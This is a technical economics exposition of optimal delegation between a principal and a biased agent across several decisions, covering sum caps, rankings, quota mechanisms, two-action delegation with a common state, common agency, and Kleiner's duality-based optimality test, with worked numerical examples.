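With two decisions, the ranking's extra loss of 0.028 comes from fixing the gap between the actions. Both the ranking and the fixed total make the actions add up to 1, but the ranking also sets the gap at 1/3. The gap between two uniform states averages 1/3 with a variance of 1/18. An error in the gap is split evenly between the two actions, so their squared errors add up to half the square of the gap error. The extra expected loss is therefore half of 1/18, which is 1/36, or 0.028. In the state (0.9, 0.3), the principal's loss is 0.056 under the ranking and 0.020 under the fixed total.

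Fixing both the sum and the sum of squares falls between fixing only the sum and using a ranking. With two decisions, it is equivalent to a ranking. With three, the loss is about 0.111 under its best version and 0.125 under a ranking. As the number of decisions grows, these losses approach 0.100 and 0.167, respectively.

When the bias really is constant, the loss from a ranking is therefore never more than twice the loss from a fixed total. With many decisions, the extra loss is small compared with the loss from no discretion, so a ranking is a good safeguard against misjudging the agent's preferences. The comparison also depends on how sure the principal is that the agent wants differences of the right size. From the formula for α, a fixed total beats a ranking only if α is within 1/√(N + 1) of 1. For two decisions, α can be anywhere between about 0.42 and 1.58. For a hundred, it has to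 lie between 0.90 and 1.10, because each decision adds to the loss from a wrong α under a fixed total, while the total loss from a ranking hardly rises.

### Decisions that arrive one at a time

A supervisor who must settle one employee's bonus before he evaluates the next cannot submit a ranking. The principal can instead give him the list of actions and let him use each once, in any order. Frankel calls this a sequential quota.

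When decisions are made one at a time, increasing differences are no longer enough to make every type behave alike. Suppose there are two employees and one bonus, and the first employee turns out to be average. The principal may think an average employee hardly deserves a bonus and want to save it for the next one, who may be excellent. The supervisor may think average is nearly as good as excellent and award it now. If they saw both employees together, they would agree to reward the better one. Here they disagree because they are comparing a known state with an uncertain one. To behave alike, they must agree on how to rank gambles as well as states. They do under squared losses, because both then compare the current state with the average of the states still to come. Frankel shows that with squared losses and a wide enough set of types, the best sequential quota is worst-case optimal.

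With two uniform states, the agent uses the lower action first if the first state is below 1/2, the average of the second state, which he has not yet seen. Half the time the lower action goes to a first state that averages 1/4, and half the time to a second state that averages 1/2. The best lower action is the average of these, 3/8, and the best higher action is 5/8. These are closer together than the 1/3 and 2/3 under the ranking because the agent must use the remaining action for the second state, even when it does not fit.

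The principal's loss is 0.135, compared with 0.111 when the agent sees both states first. With three decisions, the list is roughly 0.305, 0.5 and 0.695, and her loss is 0.174 instead of 0.125. A fixed total also works for decisions that arrive one at a time, provided the bias is constant. With two decisions, the agent sets the first action halfway between the first state and 1/2 and uses the rest of the total for the second, so her loss is 0.125 instead of 0.083.

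### Quotas on reports

Rankings and sequential quotas fix how often the agent may take each action. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, had already applied this idea to a more general setting, where several people with private preferences make many decisions together. Each person reports his preferences on every decision, but his reports must match the frequencies with which those preferences are known to occur. The group then decides each case as if the reports were true.

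One of their examples is a vote between two people. On each issue, a person favours one side or the other, weakly (worth 1 to him) or strongly (worth 2), and the four possible preferences are equally likely. If they disagree, the person who feels more strongly should win. With a single issue, nobody would admit to a weak preference, so the best they can do is flip a coin when they disagree. With many issues, each person has to claim each of the four preferences on a quarter of them. If he claims to feel strongly about an issue that matters little to him, he uses up a claim that he needs for one that matters more.

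He must sometimes lie, because his true preferences will rarely fall exactly into quarters. But the share of issues on which he must lie shrinks as the number of issues grows. Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that, without any payments, a group can come arbitrarily close to the average payoffs of any efficient rule, meaning one that no other rule can improve on for someone, on average, without making anyone else worse off. A person who is as truthful as his quota permits can also be nearly sure of his target payoff whatever the others do. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the definition of approximate truthfulness, but the theorem still holds.

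The proof assumes that the quotas match the true distribution and that there are many independent copies of the same problem, so that actual frequencies are close to the expected ones. With five issues, or with fifty that all depend on one hidden fact, a person's true preferences can be far from his quota.

### When the quota does not fit

*Quota Mechanisms* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2023) works out how much goes wrong in these cases. In one example, a regulator limits the share of patients to whom a doctor may prescribe opioids. A doctor who likes to prescribe them will then give them to the patients who need them most. But if an unusually large number of his patients need them, the limit may force him to refuse some who do.

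Take the case of one agent and a finite number of possible states. Ball and Kattwinkel show that the average error per decision is at most

(number of possible states − 1) × (distance between the quota and the actual frequencies).

The error in a decision is the probability that the agent gets the wrong outcome, and the distance is the smallest share of cases that would have to change for the frequencies to match the quota.

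The bound needs the multiplier because one mismatch can set off a "cascade of lies". Suppose a teacher has one A, one B and one C to give, and his three students deserve A, A and B. He could meet the quota with one wrong grade by giving an A student the C. But he prefers to give the B student the C and one of the A students the B, because two small injustices seem better to him than one large one. Two of the three grades are then wrong. The distance is 1/3 and the multiplier is 2, so the bound is 2/3, exactly the share of grades that are wrong.

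The bound applies only if the rule the principal wants is cyclically monotone, meaning that the agent cannot gain in total by rotating outcomes among any group of states, so that each state gets the outcome meant for the next. Such a rotation leaves the frequency of each outcome unchanged, so a quota cannot prevent it, and the agent must have no wish to do it. The condition is mild in most delegation problems. If the agent has increasing differences, every rule under which the action never falls as the state rises satisfies it. It is also exactly the condition under which the principal could implement the rule with payments, so with many decisions a quota can replace payments.

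Chance mismatches shrink as the number of decisions grows. Ball and Kattwinkel calculate that under a suitable quota, a doctor with 100 patients will give the wrong medication to at most five of them on average. More patients do not correct a quota based on a wrong estimate of the population, but the damage is roughly proportional to the mistake. If the regulator underestimates the need for a drug by one percentage point, fewer than 2% of a busy doctor's patients will get the wrong prescription. Ball and Kattwinkel also prove that no other way of linking the decisions has a better guarantee against mistaken estimates.

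In the running example, too, if the principal's estimate of the average state is off by δ in every decision, a fixed total and a ranking each add Nδ² to her loss. With δ = 0.1, this is 0.02 for two decisions and 0.10 for ten, which is more than the 0.083 she loses under a correct fixed total. So a principal with many decisions should worry more about her estimate of the average than about an unlucky draw of the states. If she has no reliable estimate of the distribution at all, linking may not help her, as *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026) finds under certain symmetry conditions.

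## Two decisions that depend on one hidden fact

When every decision depends on the same fact, the agent has nothing to trade, so a sum cap or a ranking gains the principal nothing over separate limits. For example, the strength of demand may determine both how much a firm should produce and how much it should advertise, so a manager who knows it wants more of both or less of both. The principal can still gain by linking the decisions in another way if she disagrees with the agent more about one than about the other.

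In *Optimal delegation with multi-dimensional decisions*, Koessler and Martimort (2012) study two actions and one state s. Their earlier working paper, *Multidimensional communication mechanisms* (2008), gives proofs. The state is uniform between 0 and 1. The agent wants both actions to equal s, while the principal wants the first to be s + δ₁ and the second to be s + δ₂, with δ₂ at least as large as δ₁. Each side's loss is the total squared distance from its ideal pair.

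Here the principal wants more than the agent does, the reverse of the running example, so she needs floors instead of caps. For a single decision with a bias of size δ, a floor of 2δ replaces the cap of 1 − 2β, and her loss is the same as before.

### The average and the spread

Any pair of actions has an average m and a spread d, where d is half the amount by which the second action exceeds the first. Let δ be the average of the two biases and D half the difference between them. In these terms, the losses are

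agent: 2(m − s)² + 2d²

principal: 2(m − s − δ)² + 2(d − D)².

The agent wants an average of s and no spread. The principal wants a higher average, s + δ, and a spread of D. With biases of 0.1 and 0.3, δ is 0.2 and D is 0.1, so in state 0.5 the principal wants 0.6 and 0.8, an average of 0.7 with a spread of 0.1.

Moving from two equal actions to a spread of d reduces her loss by 4Dd − 2d² and raises his by 2d². When d is small, d² is much smaller than d, so her loss falls by much more than his rises. With D = 0.1, a spread of 0.01 reduces her loss by 0.0038 and raises his by 0.0002.

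The simplest way to use this is to require the second action to exceed the first by exactly 2D. The agent then chooses s − D and s + D, which gives him the average he wants and gives the principal the spread she wants. With biases of 0.1 and 0.3, her loss falls from 0.10 under full discretion to 0.08. But the average is still too low for her in every state.

### Paying with spread

The principal can also require a larger spread when the average is lower. The agent wants a lower average than she does, so he is tempted to act as if the state were lower than it is. The larger spread discourages this, as a charge for low averages might if she could use money. The agent dislikes spread equally in every state but values a lower average more when the state is low, so he accepts the larger spread only when the state is low enough.

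This works even when the biases are so large that separate limits are useless. If the biases are 0.5 and 1, a principal using separate floors ignores the agent and fixes the actions at 1 and 1.5, for a loss of 0.167. If she instead lets him choose between the pairs (0.9, 1.55) and (1.1, 1.45), her loss falls to 0.154. The first pair has the lower average and the larger spread. He chooses it when s is below 1/2 and the second pair when s is above 1/2.

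The same construction works for any two biases that differ. Start with the best fixed pair. Permit one pair whose average is lower by e and whose spread is larger by δe/D, and another whose average is higher by e and whose spread is smaller by δe/D. The agent switches between them exactly at s = 1/2, and the principal's loss is

1/6 − e + 2e² + 2δ²e²/D².

For small enough e, this is below 1/6, the loss from fixing both actions. Her gain is proportional to e because the average now follows the state, while her added losses grow only with e². This supports the published abstract's claim that delegation is always strictly valuable when the biases differ.

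The construction fails when the biases are equal. The principal then wants no spread, and any spread hurts her as much as it hurts the agent, just as a lottery would. With a uniform state, lotteries cannot improve on the best interval for a single decision, so spread cannot help here either. She should set the same floor for both decisions, and linking them does not help her. McGovern and colleagues use the same situation, identical decisions with one common state, to show that linking does not improve a principal's worst-case guarantee.

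### Finding the best rule

The best rule sets an average and a spread for every state. To find it, Koessler and Martimort replace both with a single function, the agent's payoff. It is easier here to work with half his loss,

w(s) = (m − s)² + d².

If the state rises slightly and the agent keeps the same pair, w changes at the rate −2(m − s). Switching to another permitted pair makes no further difference to a first approximation, because he had already chosen his best one. Therefore w′ = −2(m − s), where w′ is the slope of w. Once the principal knows w and its slope, she can work out both the average and the spread:

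m = s − w′/2 and d = √(w − w′²/4).

Substituting these into her loss and averaging over the states gives

2δ² + 2D² + 2∫[w + δw′ − 2D√(w − w′²/4)] ds.

The first two terms are her loss under full discretion. She chooses the function w to make the integral as small as possible.

The square root appears because the agent's loss depends on the square of the spread, while the principal's benefit depends on the spread itself. In the standard problem with money, the payment enters both sides' payoffs in proportion. The principal can then eliminate the slope from the integral, which often lets her find the best action for each state separately. With the root, she has to choose the whole function at once, using the calculus of variations, because changing w in one state changes its slope nearby, and therefore the averages and spreads there. The root also has an infinite slope where the spread is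 zero, so Koessler and Martimort need special theorems to show that a best function exists.

With a uniform state, s itself does not appear in the integral. In such problems, a certain combination of w and w′ stays constant along the best function. Here this gives

d = 2Dw/(w + k),

where k is a positive constant that depends on the biases. The spread is largest where the agent's loss is largest. Under the best rule, the average is always above s, so w falls as the state rises, and the spread falls with it.

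At the two ends of the range, states 0 and 1, the actions must also differ from the agent's ideal in the same proportions as the principal's ideal does. With biases of 0.1 and 0.3, this means the second action must exceed s by three times as much as the first does. In state 0, both actions are above even the principal's ideal, and in state 1 both are below it.

### A curve of permitted pairs

Solving these equations numerically for biases of 0.1 and 0.3 gives the following rule:

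| State | Average | Spread | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.379 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.568 |
| 0.25 | 0.397 | 0.166 | 0.231 | 0.564 |
| 0.50 | 0.521 | 0.117 | 0.404 | 0.638 |
| 0.75 | 0.756 | 0.097 | 0.660 | 0.853 |
| 1 | 1.021 | 0.011 | 1.011 | 1.032 |

The permitted pairs form a curve on a graph of the two actions. The agent never gets his ideal pair, because the spread is always positive. Pooling never occurs either, because the average rises and the spread falls throughout.

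The rule comes close to pooling in low states, where the average rises by only 0.018 between state 0 and state 0.25. The principal lets the average go slightly below 0.4, the floor she would set if the spread were fixed, but the agent has to accept nearly twice the spread she wants. In the middle of the range, the average is close to the agent's ideal and the spread is close to the principal's. Near the top, she gives up most of the spread, and in return he accepts an average slightly above his ideal.

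As the state rises, the second action falls slightly at first, rises through most of the range, and falls again near the top. Koessler and Martimort show that it falls exactly where the first action is above s. There, a further rise in the first action hurts the agent, and a fall in the second makes up for it.

Instead of describing the curve point by point, the principal can set a minimum amount by which the second action must exceed the first. This minimum depends on the average and falls as the average rises. The rule permits spreads larger than the minimum, but for any given average the agent prefers a smaller spread in every state, so he will always choose the smallest one allowed. The principal also has to forbid averages below 0.379.

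The working paper says that separate ranges, which it calls delegation sets, are never optimal when the biases differ. It proves this, and the absence of pooling, only for biases below 1/2 and for deterministic rules in which the actions change continuously with the state, under some technical conditions. The published abstract claims that the best rule is continuous and deterministic, and that the agent's payoff, the average and the spread are all strictly monotone in the state. It makes sense that lotteries do not help, because randomness hurts the agent as much as spread does without giving the principal the difference she wants.

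The exact solution depends heavily on the uniform distribution. If some states were more likely than others, s would appear in the integral and the formula for the spread would no longer hold. Koessler and Martimort expect other cases to require numerical methods, but are confident that pooling would still be less common than with a single decision. The division into average and spread also depends on squared losses.

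The restriction to two actions matters less. With more than two, D becomes the standard deviation of the biases, and the spread becomes the standard deviation of the actions. The agent cares only about the size of the spread, so the principal can choose the proportions in which the actions differ. The problem is the same as before, and her loss per decision depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the biases. Adding more decisions does not reduce this loss, whereas it does when the states are independent.

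### How much simpler rules lose

A principal may prefer a rule that is easier to explain than a curve. For example, she could fix the difference between the actions at 2D and set a floor of 2δ on their average. Her loss is then 2δ² − 8δ³/3, the same as for two separate decisions that both have the average bias. This rule involves pooling, because the agent takes the same pair of actions in every state below the floor.

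She could also set a separate floor on each action, or use the rule suggested by the payoff difference for independent states, which here is a floor on the weighted sum δ₁a₁ + δ₂a₂.

| Biases | Full discretion | Floor on weighted sum | Separate floors | Fixed difference, floor on average | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 0.15 and 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.059 | 0.057 |
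| 0.10 and 0.30 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.053 |
| 0.20 and 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.104 | 0.108 | 0.098 |

The average bias is the same in the first three rows, but the principal's loss under the best rule falls as the biases move apart. She wants some spread anyway, so she loses less by using it to learn from the agent. Under full discretion, moving the biases apart makes her worse off.

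The floor on the weighted sum never does better than separate floors in this problem if neither bias exceeds 1/2. When the floor on the sum doesn't bind, the agent takes his ideal pair, which has no spread, and the decisions have no differences for him to trade. A principal who links decisions that all depend on one fact should therefore regulate the difference between the actions as well as their total.

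Fixing the difference is better than setting separate floors when the average bias is below 1/4, and worse when it is above. With separate floors, the spread is 2D when both floors bind and falls to zero when neither does. The spread behaves roughly this way under the best rule, and this matters more when the floors are high.

Koessler and Martimort prove that the fixed-difference rule performs well when the biases are close. In the units used here, it loses at most 6D² more than the best rule. For biases of 0.1 and 0.3, this bound is 0.06, but the actual extra loss is about 0.006. The bound also doesn't show that the fixed-difference rule is better than separate floors, whose extra loss shrinks just as fast when the biases approach each other. The choice between simple rules matters mainly when the biases are far apart, and the average bias is then a better guide to that choice.

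### Two principals who share one agent

So far, one principal has controlled both decisions, but sometimes a different principal controls each one. For example, a utility commission may cap a firm's prices while an environmental agency limits its emissions. Economists call this common agency. The working paper considers two principals who each care about only one of the actions, with biases δ₁ and δ₂.

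If the agent reports to each principal in private, the limits on the two decisions are separate again. Neither principal can make her limit depend on the other's action, and what the agent wants in one decision doesn't depend on the other. So each principal sets the floor she would set alone, 2δ₁ or 2δ₂. More generally, *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) shows that menus that are best responses to each other form an equilibrium if an indifferent agent can break ties the way every principal wants. This condition holds when the agent's preferences over one principal's options don't depend on what he gets from the other.

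With biases of 0.1 and 0.3, the two principals lose 0.009 and 0.054 when they act separately, a total of 0.063. If they merged and used the best joint rule, they would lose 0.053 in total. But they may not agree to cooperate. Under the fixed-difference rule, each would lose 0.029. That total is lower than when they act separately, but the first principal would lose more than three times as much, and without payments the second cannot compensate her.

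The principals affect each other if the agent dislikes having the two actions far apart. Suppose his loss includes μ times the squared difference between the actions. The second principal still sets her floor at 0.6. When this floor binds, the agent voluntarily raises the first action towards 0.6, which is the direction the first principal wants. With μ = 0.1, the first principal can lower her floor from 0.2 to about 0.16, and she is better off. If μ is above 0.2, the agent raises the first action so much that her floor never binds, and he may raise it further than she wants. The second principal's loss is the same in either case.

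Feng studies an even closer connection, where the agent cares only about the sum of the two actions. In some equilibria, one principal offers a short list of options, and the other gives the agent full discretion within segments that match those options. Feng compares this to a franchiser who chooses among a few store formats while the franchisees adapt prices and products locally.

When reports are public, both principals receive the same report, and each has committed to a rule that turns it into her own action. Suppose their biases are 0 and 0.3. Under the rules from the private case, the first action equals the report, and the second equals the report or 0.6, whichever is higher. Koessler and Martimort show that the second principal would rather set her action to the report plus 0.3. The agent wants both actions to equal s, so he then reports s − 0.15 whenever he can, which puts the first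 action 0.15 below s and the second 0.15 above it. The second principal's loss falls from 0.054 to about 0.020, but the first no longer gets her ideal action.

The second principal uses spread as a single principal would, but the other principal bears the loss. Wherever one principal's action varies with the report, the other can exploit that variation in this way until she gets exactly what she wants, and they cannot both succeed at once. If neither action varied, each principal would prefer the floor she would set in private, under which her action does vary. Koessler and Martimort conclude that, again under some technical conditions, no equilibrium exists in which each principal chooses one rule with certainty and the actions vary continuously with the report. They leave open what happens if the principals choose their rules at random.

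If the principals cannot commit to a rule, each does what seems best to her after hearing the report, and in equilibrium the agent reveals only a range that contains the state. With biases of 0.1 and 0.3, he can tell the first principal in private whether the state is above or below 0.7, but he can tell the second nothing she would believe. In public, he can tell both whether it is above or below 0.9. Public reporting reduces the second principal's loss from 0.083 to 0.061 and raises the first's from 0.031 to 0.061. Both would have lower losses with private reports and floors they could commit to.

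## How to test whether a permitted set is the best one

In the running example, the best sum cap beats separate caps at β = 0.25 and loses to them at β = 0.10, and some other set might beat both. The principal cannot settle this by comparing sets one at a time, because there are infinitely many. In the September 2026 revision of his paper, Kleiner gives a test that a rule passes if and only if no other rule is better for the principal. The test starts by describing a rule by the payoff it gives the agent instead of by the actions, as Koessler and Martimort also did for two decisions with one hidden fact.

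### Describing a rule by the agent's payoff

With one decision, the agent's payoff is minus the squared distance between his action a and the state s, or 2sa − a² − s². He cannot affect the last term, so we can drop it and halve the rest, which leaves sa − a²/2. The highest payoff he can get in state s under a given rule is his indirect utility, U(s). Under full discretion he takes a = s and gets h(s) = s²/2. Under any other rule, U(s) is h(s) minus half the squared distance between a and s. With a cap of 0.5, for example, U(0.9) is 0.325 and h(0.9) is 0.405. The difference of 0.08 is half of 0.4².

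If we plot payoffs against the state, each permitted action a gives a straight line with slope a. The agent picks the highest line in each state, so U follows the upper edge of all these lines. U is therefore convex, meaning that its slope never falls as the state rises, and its slope in any state is the action the agent takes there. U also never exceeds h, since no rule can give the agent a higher payoff than full discretion.

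Kleiner proves the converse: any convex function that is nowhere above h is the indirect utility of some rule. To see why, take such a function and a state s where its slope is a. The straight line that touches U at s lies below U everywhere, and therefore below h. In particular, it lies below h in state a, where h equals a²/2. Rearranging this gives

U(s) ≤ as − a²/2.

The action a would therefore give the agent at least U(s). If it gives him more, the principal replaces it with a lottery whose average is a. A lottery with variance v lowers his payoff by v/2 in every state, so she can choose v to bring his payoff down to exactly U(s). In every other state, the lottery gives him the height of the straight line, which is never above U, so he has no reason to misreport. For example, U(s) = 0.5s − 0.2 is 0.075 below the payoff from the action 0.5, so the principal uses a lottery with average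 0.5 and variance 0.15.

The function must stay below h everywhere, including at values the state cannot take. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function 2s − 1.6 is convex and lies below h, but no rule produces it. Its slope requires an average action of 2, which gives the agent at most 2s − 2. The function exceeds h at s = 2, where it equals 2.4 and h equals 2.

With several decisions, the payoff from an action a is a·s − |a|²/2, where a·s is the sum of the products aᵢsᵢ and |a|² is the sum of the squares aᵢ². The lines become planes, but the rest of the argument is the same.

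This description makes the problem much easier to handle because the average of two convex functions below h is also convex and below h. The principal can therefore mix any two rules to get a third, but she cannot average two permitted sets this way without lotteries.

### Weights on the agent's payoff

In the same units, the principal's payoff from one decision is a(s − β) − a²/2, which is the agent's payoff minus βa. Since a is the slope of U, her payoff in state s is U(s) − βU′(s). With a uniform state, it averages

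∫U(s) ds − β[U(1) − U(0)].

The slope no longer appears, leaving a weighted sum of the agent's payoffs. The weight is spread evenly over the states between 0 and 1, with an extra β on state 0 and −β on state 1. Kleiner calls this weight the virtual value. It measures how much the principal gains when the agent's payoff in a state rises slightly, after allowing for the changes in action this requires in nearby states.

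Inside the range of states, a small bump in the agent's payoff U raises the action on one side of the bump and lowers it on the other. With a uniform state these changes cancel on average, so the principal shares the agent's gain. They don't cancel at the top of the range, because the agent's payoff in state 1 can rise only if his action rises in the states just below it, and the principal already thinks his actions are too high.

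With two decisions, the same calculation along each axis gives the weights for the running example:

| States | Weight |
|---|---|
| Inside the square | 1 |
| West and south edges (one component is 0) | β |
| North and east edges (one component is 1) | −β |

The inside weight is per unit of area and the edge weights are per unit of length. Under full discretion, U is (s₁² + s₂²)/2 and the weighted sum is 1/3 − β. The principal's expected loss under any rule is

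2/3 − 2β + 2β² − 2 × (weighted sum),

which here gives 2β², as before. To reduce her loss she has to increase the weighted sum.

For other distributions and biases, let f be the density of the state and g(s) the principal's ideal action. The weight inside the range is

f − div[(g − s)f],

where div adds up the derivative of each component with respect to its own coordinate. On the boundary, the weight is f times the component of g − s that points straight out of the range. For one decision with a constant bias, the inside weight is f + βf′. This is the expression that determined earlier whether a gap in the permitted range helps the principal: a gap lowers U, which is good for her only where the weight is negative.

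### The condition on each pool

Any rule divides the states into pools, and all states in a pool lead to the same action. The slope of U gives the action, so the graph of U is a plane over each pool. A pool contains only one state wherever the agent takes his ideal action.

A plane below h can touch it at no more than one point, because h curves upward everywhere. If the agent takes a definite action a throughout the pool, the plane touches h at s = a, the point at which a would be his ideal action. If he gets a lottery, the plane lies strictly below h.

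Write μ_Q for the weights on the states in a pool Q, and m for their total. The rule is optimal if and only if almost every pool satisfies m ≥ 0 and

∫V dμ_Q ≤ m·V(a) for every convex function V.

If the pool gets a lottery, the right side is zero. In words, no other feasible payoffs for the agent would give the principal a higher weighted sum on that pool alone. When the pools are lines, which have no area, μ_Q comes from the weights in a thin band around each line.

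A linear function and its negative are both convex, so the inequality must hold with equality for linear functions. The weighted average of the states in the pool must therefore equal the action taken there. For a cap on one decision, this is the familiar condition that the cap should equal the principal's expected ideal action given that the cap binds.

It is easy to see why passing the test is enough. Let V now be the agent's payoff under any competing rule. On each pool with a definite action,

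∫V dμ_Q ≤ m·V(a) ≤ m·h(a) = m·U(a) = ∫U dμ_Q.

The first step is the test itself. The second holds because V cannot exceed h and m is not negative. The last holds because U is a plane on the pool and a is the weighted average of the pool's states. For a pool with a lottery, the test implies that the weighted sum of V is at most zero and the weighted sum of U is exactly zero. Adding up the results for all the pools shows that the competing rule is no better, even if it uses lotteries.

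### Why the best rule always passes

The other direction requires duality, a method from linear programming that proves a solution optimal by finding a matching upper bound. Here, the principal looks for a second set of weights γ, none of them negative, such that every convex function has at least as large a sum under γ as under her own weights μ. For any feasible U,

∫U dμ ≤ ∫U dγ ≤ ∫h dγ,

so the last quantity limits what any rule can achieve.

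For one decision with β = 1/4, we can test the cap of 1/2 by keeping the weights on states below 1/2 and replacing all those from 1/2 to 1 with a single weight of 1/4 at 1/2. The upper bound is then the integral of s²/2 from 0 to 1/2, plus 1/4 of h(1/2), or about 0.0521. The cap gives the principal exactly this bound, so no rule can do better.

Such a matching bound always exists, because some convex functions, such as h − 1, lie strictly below h. Standard results then guarantee that the lowest upper bound equals the highest feasible payoff. An earlier paper on selling, *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist* (2014), also writes a seller's revenue as a weighted sum of the buyer's payoffs. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos expected the standard results to fail in their problem and needed a longer proof. If a buyer's values for two goods are uniform between 0 and 1, the weights inside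 the square of possible values are negative, since what the buyer keeps is mostly money that the seller doesn't collect. Delegation involves no payments, so the inside weights are usually positive.

When the bound matches the payoff under U, both inequalities above must be equalities. Equality in the second means that γ puts weight only on states where U equals h. For the first, we can think of γ as formed by spreading each positive weight in μ around its original position and cancelling the negative weights against some of what arrives. Spreading raises the sum of a convex function unless the function is flat over the area covered. Since U's sum stays the same, each weight must stay within its own pool. Each pool touches h at no more than one point, so all of γ's weight in the pool sits at that point, as the test requires.

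### One decision

With one decision, we don't have to check every convex function separately. Each can be built from straight lines and hinges, functions that are zero up to some point t and then rise at a constant rate. An interval from s₁ to s₂ (both within the range of states) is therefore optimal if and only if

- no state in the interval has a negative weight,
- for every t at or above s₂, the sum of (x − t) × weight over all states x ≥ t is at most zero, and exactly zero at t = s₂,
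- the mirror image of this holds below s₁.

The sum in the second condition is the principal's gain from tilting U upwards from t onwards. In the uniform case it equals

(1 − t)(1 − t − 2β)/2,

which is zero at t = 1 − 2β and negative between there and 1. This confirms the cap of 1 − 2β. At β = 1/4, a cap of 0.4 gives a sum of 0.03, so the principal should raise it, and a cap of 0.6 gives −0.02, so she should lower it.

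Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation With an Application to Tariff Caps*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions for an interval to be optimal. Kleiner shows that in his setting the conditions above are equivalent to theirs, although his test also rules out improvements that use lotteries. The principal's payoff is linear in U, so if a small upward tilt that needs a lottery would help her, a larger tilt that raises U to h would also help her, and it needs no lottery. Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020), in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, had found the same equivalence for a proposer facing someone who can veto, and conjectured that it held more widely for Amador and Bagwell's conditions.

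The weights also explain why log-concave densities lead to intervals. With a constant bias, the inside weight divided by f is 1 plus β times the slope of log f. If f is log-concave, that slope never rises, so the weight can change sign at most once, from positive to negative. The end weights fit this pattern because they are positive at the bottom and negative at the top. Kleiner proves that some interval is optimal whenever the states with positive weight form an interval.

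Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk give a graphical test for a single decision. They turn the problem into one of choosing what information to disclose, and plot a curve that depends on the payoffs and the distribution. In the uniform case, the curve is m²/2 + βm for m between 0 and 1. The best cap is where this curve meets a line with slope 1 drawn back from its right-hand end, provided the curve stays below the line in between. At β = 1/4, the line is m − 1/4, and it meets the curve at m = 1/2. Their method also gives conditions under which the best set is a single action or has a gap in the middle. But it relies on the equivalence between delegation and disclosure, which does not hold when there are several decisions.

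### Convex sets with a smooth boundary

Suppose now that losses are squared and the permitted set is convex, with a smooth boundary and no part outside the range of states. Since the agent chooses the nearest permitted point, all states on a ray that leaves the boundary at a right angle lead to the same action, and each pool is one of these rays. Kleiner shows that the set is optimal if and only if

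- the weight is nowhere negative inside the set, and
- on almost every ray, the weights have a total of at least zero and pass the hinge check for one decision, with distance from the boundary in place of the state.

If the boundary is curved, neighbouring rays fan out and the thin band between them widens with distance, so the outer states count for more than they would on parallel rays.

An agent who exaggerates gives an example. Suppose his ideal pair is equally likely to lie anywhere in a disc of radius 1, and the principal wants only two-thirds of the change he wants. Leaving out the constant density, the weight is 5/3 inside the disc and −1/3 on its edge. If she permits a smaller disc of radius ρ, the sum on each ray is zero at the boundary when

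(1 − ρ)(2 + ρ) = 1.2,

so ρ is about 0.525. All the other comparisons hold as well. A ceiling on the sum of squares, which the payoff difference could only suggest, is therefore exactly optimal when the states themselves fill a disc.

The general test also covers sets with straight edges, such as a sum cap in the running example. For a sum cap, the pools are lines parallel to the diagonal, along which the difference between the two components is constant. If the cap always binds, the total that balances the weights is 1 − 2β on every line. The hinge check requires (x²/4) − βx to be at most zero, where x is how far the total still has to rise to reach the end of the line. This holds for x up to 4β. The longest line is the diagonal, where the total runs from 0 to 2, so a sum cap at 1 − 2β passes if β is at least 1/2.

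At β = 1/4, no cap on the sum passes the test, because balancing the weights requires a cap of 1 on the diagonal but a cap of 1/2 on the line where the components differ by 1/2. The earlier cap of 0.65 was a compromise between these two values. Kleiner finds that the best set has a curved boundary for every bias between 0 and 1/2.

### What a failed test shows

When a set fails the test, the principal can tell where to change it from the pools that fail. At β = 1/4, separate caps of 0.5 pass in states where exactly one cap binds and the other component is above 0, but they fail in two other places.

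The first is the corner where both components exceed 0.5 and the agent takes 0.5 in each decision. The total weight there is zero, but the weighted sum of each component's distance above 0.5 is −0.031 instead of zero. The principal would gain from a rule that makes the agent's payoff rise less steeply towards the top corner, which means lower actions when both components are high.

The caps also fail on the south edge, where the second component is 0. The states from 0.5 to 1 on this edge form one pool, and all of them have positive weight. Their weighted average is 0.75, but the agent's action is only 0.5. The principal should therefore allow a higher first action when the second is close to 0. The same holds on the west edge with the two components swapped. Even adding only the pairs (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) to the box lowers the principal's loss from 0.083 to about 0.076. For example, an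 agent in state (0.9, 0.1) then takes (0.6, 0) instead of (0.5, 0.1), which lowers the principal's loss in that state from 0.085 to 0.025.

The signs of the weights also help us search for a better set. A pool of more than one state must contain both positive and negative weights, because the principal lowers the agent's payoff in some states only in order to hold it down in others. If the weights are positive everywhere inside the range, every such pool that contains inside states must reach a part of the boundary where the weight is negative. In the running example, that part is the north or east edge, so we can build the pools inwards from those edges.

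### When lotteries are unnecessary

The same signs limit where a lottery could be useful. Suppose the weight is positive everywhere in the interior of the range, and let K be the region containing all states with negative weight and every state between them. Kleiner proves that the best rule gives an agent in any interior state outside K a definite action, which changes continuously with the state.

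The proof holds the agent's payoff U fixed in the states with negative weight and raises it as far as possible everywhere else. This cannot make the principal worse off, so the best rule must already have these higher payoffs. Outside K, the fixed payoffs alone cannot determine how high U can go. The plane that supports U there must also touch h somewhere, and a plane that touches h corresponds to a specific action.

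If the states with negative weight all lie on one face of the range, such as a single edge of the square, K contains no inside states. Lotteries are then unnecessary, except perhaps in a group of states with probability zero, and there is a best permitted set that is connected, or all in one piece. This case arises if states are uniform and the agent has a constant bias in only one of two decisions.

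In the running example, the negative weights lie on two edges, and K is the half of the square where the components add up to more than 1. The result therefore rules out lotteries only in the other half. The best rule for this example needs no lotteries in either half, but Kleiner has to show this by checking that rule itself.

### What the test assumes

The agent's payoff from each action must be a straight-line function of the state, apart from terms he cannot affect. Squared losses meet this condition. Without it, U need not be convex, and the characterisation of feasible rules fails. Kleiner argues, citing his work with Navin Kartik, that the problem then becomes much harder because ruling out small misreports is no longer enough to rule out large ones.

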